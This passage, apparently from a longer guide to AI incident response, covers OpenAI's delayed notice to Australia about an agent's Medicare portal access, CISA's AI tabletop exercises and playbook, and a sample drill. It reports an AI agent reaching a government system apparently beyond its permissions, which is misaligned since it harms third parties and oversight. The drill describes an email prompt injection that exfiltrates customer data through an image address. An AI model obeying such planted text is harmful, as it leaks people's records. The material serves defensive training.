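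OpenAI's report of 26 August doesn't mention Medicare. The company may not yet have known about the Medicare access, or may have left it out because the report covers only events connected with Hugging Face. After the July attack, OpenAI searched millions of past runs for similar behaviour and may have found the Medicare access that way. If so, the alerts in use in June had missed it, and OpenAI could find it only because it had kept its transcripts.

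Hugging Face had expelled the intruders a week before OpenAI called, so it mainly learned from the call who they were. If the Australian government had received no alarm of its own, it depended entirely on OpenAI to learn there was anything to investigate. The government could also have lost evidence during the delay. A portal that keeps access logs for 60 days would have deleted those from 18 June before OpenAI made contact. With 90-day retention, the government would have had six days left to save them. The dates don't show what the agent read or changed, so they can't be used to judge the harm.

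None of OpenAI's 30-minute targets would have shortened the notification delay. Its plan calls for deciding who coordinates notice to affected parties "where appropriate", but sets no deadline. A company that runs agents should set one, counted from the first credible suspicion, name the person who decides whether to notify, and rehearse the process in a tabletop exercise. The first message needs only the date, the network address the agent used and any account it touched, so that the victim can find the relevant logs and stop their deletion.

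## The CISA tabletop exercises of 2024, and how to run one

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an invented incident, adds new information at set times (the scenario events) and asks what the group would do next. Nobody touches a live system. The exercise mainly requires a few hours of the participants' time, which is worthwhile if they discover that nobody knows who is allowed to contact a victim.

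The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities. In 2024 it held two exercises on AI incidents through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with industry.

### Reston and San Francisco

More than 50 specialists met at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, on 13 June 2024 for what CISA called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. The group spent four hours working through a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system and discussing what each organisation would tell the others. Participants came from companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Protect AI, and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency.

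FedScoop's *CISA leads its first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reported that the exercise had three modules. Participants mainly discussed how to understand AI-related incidents, what information to share, and how to improve cooperation between companies and government. CISA kept the details private at the time, which Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) described as standard practice. CISA later posted the scenario on its website.

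Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, said one aim was a common vocabulary. Companies need one because they can disagree about whether an AI failure is a security incident. US federal law defines an incident broadly, as an event that jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system. A leak like EchoLeak fits this definition, even though nobody broke into an account. But a developer might record the same leak as a model error and send it to the team that improves answers, where it could wait for weeks.

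According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, participants were to examine how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident, find weaknesses in their response plans, and work out what government, industry and foreign partners need from one another.

The exercise had more than 50 participants and lasted 240 minutes, so each had less than five minutes to speak on average. That is enough time to meet people and compare procedures, but not to test any one company's response in detail. Romans told Axios that the exercise helped CISA learn whom to contact at each company after an AI incident, and the companies learn whom to contact in government.

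Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, hosted a second exercise in San Francisco in September 2024, using a financial services scenario. AI companies and infrastructure businesses that were adding AI to their operations helped CISA test a draft playbook, a written guide to sharing information. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises, so the September group was probably about twice the size of the June one. Testing the draft in a scenario makes sense because participants can discover which questions it fails to answer.

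### The playbook

CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. During the exercises it was called the *AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook*. The new title fits its wider scope, which includes vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited yet. According to CISA, the playbook explains how JCDC partners can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what the agency may do with that information. It includes a checklist for sharing it.

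For an email assistant that has leaked data, a useful report to CISA would contain:

- the product, its version and the company that hosts the model
- when the leak began and how someone noticed it
- the hostile text, and how it reached the prompt
- the address that received the data
- what the company has already blocked or switched off
- what help it wants
- who may see the report

The last item is usually a Traffic Light Protocol label. TLP:RED restricts a report to named recipients, for example, and TLP:CLEAR lets anyone share it.

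Companies often hesitate to report because the information might later be used against them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, also abbreviated CISA but separate from the agency, reduces this risk. It protects companies from liability when they share defensive measures or cyber threat indicators, such as an attacker's server address. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. In the email example, the company could send the hostile text and the destination address, but should leave out the leaked customer records. The protection covers only the sharing, so those customers could still sue over the leak.

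The protection may not last. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported in November 2026 that Congress had extended the law only until 11 December. The House's defence bill would extend it through 2035 and add a legal definition of AI, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that banks and utilities are among the industries lobbying for the extension. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul, the chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech. A company's lawyer should therefore check whether the law is in force on the day of a report.

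Once CISA finishes the detailed rules, a 2022 law will require covered organisations to tell it about a cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* reported that the government had missed two target dates for the rules and set a third for September 2026. One expert estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply. The draft rules would also require them to keep records of a reported incident for two years.

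### Whether anyone will answer

The playbook asks companies to send information to CISA, which has shrunk since the playbook was written. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* reported that CISA had lost roughly a third of its staff and its work with industry was significantly diminished. Organisations that used to ask CISA for help were turning to industry alliances and consultants instead.

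CISA has begun to hire again. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reported in November 2026 that the agency had added more than 200 people and expected to add over 400 more. According to figures given at a hearing earlier that month, it had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. It is unclear how many of the new staff will work on AI incidents.

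CISA promised to update the playbook regularly, but no later edition appears to be public. The agency's new strategy might lead to one. MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reported that CISA would start reviewing its core services within 60 days of 26 October 2026 and planned to modernise its exercises.

In July 2026 the White House also announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the repair of software flaws (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). A White House official told CNN that it should prevent several teams from wasting effort on the same flaw. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that CISA helps manage it and that companies should consider how liability and confidentiality would work before they join. Another body, ANCHOR-CI, gives companies a formal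 way to advise the government on infrastructure security (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). A company whose assistant is currently leaking data instead needs a person it can reach by phone.

That person may not be at CISA. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found CISA missing from public discussion of the president's new AI task force, and cited experts who thought the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure companies without the agency. Before an exercise, a company should call every outside contact in its response plan and confirm that the person still works there and handles AI incidents.

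Companies outside the JCDC can use newer guides to AI incident response, which OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, each published in 2025. These guides are better suited than CISA's playbook to planning a company's internal response, because the playbook is mainly about sharing information with others.

Other organisations have run or planned exercises. FS-ISAC (2024), through which financial companies share information about threats, invited members to a half-day exercise in October 2024. Its scenario involved deepfakes and trading algorithms that undermine public confidence in the financial sector, so AI was the attacker's tool, not the target. US federal security chiefs were preparing their second government-wide exercise in October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*. CISA (2024) also offers a template for financial companies, a 16-page manual with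 blanks for the organisation's name and the date.

### A two-hour exercise for a leaking email assistant

This example uses an invented insurance broker with 800 employees. Its assistant searches incoming mail and internal files, and an outside provider hosts the model. Four weeks ago a stranger sent an email containing hidden instructions. When an employee asks about a claim, the assistant retrieves that email and customer files. As in EchoLeak, details from the files then go to the attacker in a web address, in this case the address of an image in the answer.

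Eight people take part:

| Role | Task |
| --- | --- |
| Facilitator | Keeps time, hands out the alerts and answers questions from a prepared sheet |
| Recorder | Writes down each decision, the time and who made it |
| Incident lead | Assigns work and settles disagreements |
| Security analyst | Explains what the company could find in its SIEM |
| Developer | Explains what the assistant can reach and how to restrict it |
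| Lawyer or privacy officer | Decides who must be told, and by when |
| Business manager | Has authority to switch the assistant off |
| Provider | Plays the provider's support desk by phone from another room |

The usual incident lead should watch while a deputy leads, because a real incident may happen while the lead is on holiday. Participants should use the contact lists and response plans they would have on an ordinary day. If someone says "I'd call Priya" and Priya's number isn't on any list, the recorder notes the missing number as a gap.

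The facilitator marks every page "EXERCISE" and tells the real on-call staff about the meeting, so that nobody mistakes a printed alert for a real one. The facilitator explains the rules in the first 10 minutes, then allows 18 minutes for each scenario event and 20 minutes for discussion at the end.

| Minute | What the group sees | Decision | Measure of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | SIEM alert: an answer from the assistant made an employee's mail program contact a new outside address. The request was 1,912 characters long. The injection detector had flagged nothing. | Is this an incident, and who leads the response? | The group names a lead within 5 minutes and starts a written timeline. |
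| 28 | Trace of the conversation: the assistant retrieved document 4471, but the log has no message text. Document 4471 arrived 29 days ago, and the company deletes its mail records after 30. | Where else might the evidence be? | Within 10 minutes, the group names two other sources and someone who can open each, and stops the deletion. |
| 46 | Decoy alert: the account `backup-02` has opened a decoy file on the shared drive. | Is this a second intrusion? | One person investigates while the others keep working on the leak. Nobody closes the alert without a written reason. |
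| 64 | SIEM search: two more employees' programs have contacted the same address. Only the provider has the text of the conversations. | Who calls the provider, and what do they ask for? | The caller reaches the provider's security team within 10 minutes and asks it to preserve its logs. |
| 82 | The provider's reply: one conversation included a file on 1,200 customers, and a repair will take at least two days. The claims department says it can't clear today's backlog without the assistant. | Switch the assistant off, restrict it or leave it running? Who tells the customers? | Someone with authority decides within 10 minutes, and the developer can explain how to carry out the decision. |

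These time limits are suggestions. A company that has never run an exercise will probably miss several of them, and its first results can serve as a baseline.

By design, the detector reports nothing in the opening alert. Some participants will probably take this as evidence that nothing is wrong, so the discussion should cover the possibility that the detector missed the attack.

The missing text at minute 28 matches OpenTelemetry's default settings. The mail system may still have the original email, and the employee's computer may have a copy of the assistant's answer. The facilitator has a printout of the email but hands it over only if someone asks the mail administrator for it. If anyone suggests pasting the email into an AI assistant for a summary, the recorder should note it, because the hidden instructions might work again. A company that stores message text should replace this event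 with one about a log it lacks.

The decoy alert is a false alarm, set off by a new backup job that started that morning and opened every file on the drive. The company's calendar of planned changes lists the job, but the facilitator shows the calendar only if someone asks for it. A group can fail here by dropping the leak to chase the decoy, or by dismissing the alert because backup jobs often cause false alarms. An intruder who had taken over the backup account would set off the same alert, so somebody has to check the calendar.

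During the call, the person playing the provider offers a support ticket and a reply by the next working day. The caller reaches the security team only by giving the company's account number and asking for an urgent security contact. If nobody can find the account number within 10 minutes, the facilitator notes the failure and continues. The provider should preserve its logs, search for other conversations that used document 4471, and say whether it can block the destination. After the exercise, someone should call the real provider, explain that this is a test, and find out how its process works.

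In the final event, the group must decide with incomplete information. The file on 1,200 customers entered the prompt, but the attacker may not have received all of it. If each customer's details take 100 characters, a request of 1,912 characters can carry the details of about 19 customers, or somewhat more with compression. If all three requests were about that long, the attacker probably has details of fewer than 60 people. A good lawyer in this exercise will ask for that estimate and ask how the company would identify the affected customers.

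The group could remove outside email from the assistant's search, which would stop new attacks of this kind while letting staff search internal files. Blocking images and links in the assistant's answers would stop data from leaving the company by this route, though perhaps not by others. Warning staff would achieve little, because the victims only asked an ordinary question. The safest choice is to switch the assistant off at once, then restore it without outside email after the developer has confirmed that the restriction works. The company can't retrieve leaked records, so preventing a leak is worth an hour of lost work that staff can make up later. A full repair could take much longer than two days, as it did for EchoLeak.

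The decision fails the test if nobody present can carry it out. The developer should name the setting, say who has permission to change it and estimate how long the change takes. The group should also agree on a condition for turning the assistant back on, and choose who will tell customers and who will fill in a report for CISA.

In the last 20 minutes, the recorder reads out the times and the group lists what went wrong. Each problem needs an owner, a due date and a fix specific enough to check later, such as "add the account number and security contact to the on-call page by Friday" rather than "improve communication with the provider." The company can repeat the exercise six months later with a different leak and compare the times.

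### Do tabletop exercises help?

There is little evidence on whether tabletop exercises improve the response to real cyber incidents, and much of it is participants' opinions. Kyle Wilhoit of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Axios that the June 2024 exercise helped identify potential new threats. CISA published favourable comments from a dozen participants and officials, several of them from companies that sell AI security products. None of these comments shows that anyone later responded to an incident faster.

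OpenAI's case shows that attending an exercise is weak evidence that a company is ready. OpenAI took part in the June exercise, which was largely about sharing information, and its head of security praised the event. Two years later, the company took at least 10 days to tell the Australian government about its agent's access to the Medicare portal. The people involved may have been different, and an exercise about attacks on AI systems may not have prepared them for an incident caused by an agent. One case also can't show that the exercise had no effect.

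A large company could test whether tabletop exercises help by choosing half its business units at random to hold one this quarter. It could then give every unit the same unannounced drill and compare how long the two groups take to name a lead, reach the provider and restrict the assistant. Comparing companies that hold exercises with companies that don't would be misleading, because the first group probably also spends more on security. A drill is still easier than a real incident, but timing the response would be more informative than asking participants whether they found the exercise useful.

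Tabletop exercises can reveal a missing phone number or a disagreement about who has authority. This format doesn't test whether the SIEM would have raised the alert, because the facilitator gives the alert to the group on paper. A company could therefore do well in the exercise above and still fail to detect a real leak.

The chance that a company stops an attack is d × a × r, where d is the chance that a detector or rule notices the attack, a is the chance that its alert then reaches someone, and r is the chance that this person's team responds in time. Suppose a company starts with d = 0.2, a = 0.9 and r = 0.5.

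| Change | Calculation | Chance of stopping the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 9% |
| Exercises raise r to 0.9 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 16% |
| Better detection raises d to 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 36% |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 65% |

The numbers are invented, and a company with good detectors and a confused team would gain more from exercises. But a company that only holds meetings won't find out whether its main weakness is its detectors or its team.

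### Adding a live test

A live test measures d and a directly. The company creates a test mailbox with invented customer files and sends it an email containing a harmless planted instruction, such as a request to load an image from an address the company owns. A tester then asks the assistant a question that should make it retrieve the email. The analysts on duty don't know about the test, but their manager does and can stop it.

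The tester records whether the detector flagged the email, whether the SIEM raised an alert, how many minutes passed before the on-call phone rang, and whether the trace shows which document caused the request. The developer can also switch off the assistant for the test account to check that the switch works and measure how long it takes.

A good model may ignore the planted instruction, which leaves the later alarms untested. The company should therefore repeat the exercise with a test version of the application that makes the outside request itself, as if the injection had succeeded.

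One successful test doesn't show that an alert is reliable. Even if the alert arrives in 10 out of 10 independent tests, the true failure rate could be as high as about 26% at the 95% confidence level. The tests are easy to automate, so a company can run one every day and reach 100 in a little over three months. If the alert arrives every time, the limit falls to about 3%. These figures apply only to attacks like the ones tested, not to an attacker who adapts.

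Some companies hire a red team, specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission, to look for attack routes that the company's own tests don't cover. CISA has had such teams, but Bhakta reported in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (2026) that the agency's staff cuts included some of their members. Companies that relied on CISA for these tests may have to pay for them.

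It is best to run the live test a week or two before the tabletop exercise, so the facilitator can use the company's own alerts and traces as scenario events, including any fields that were empty. If the test raised no alert, the exercise can start with a call from a customer who has found their data online.
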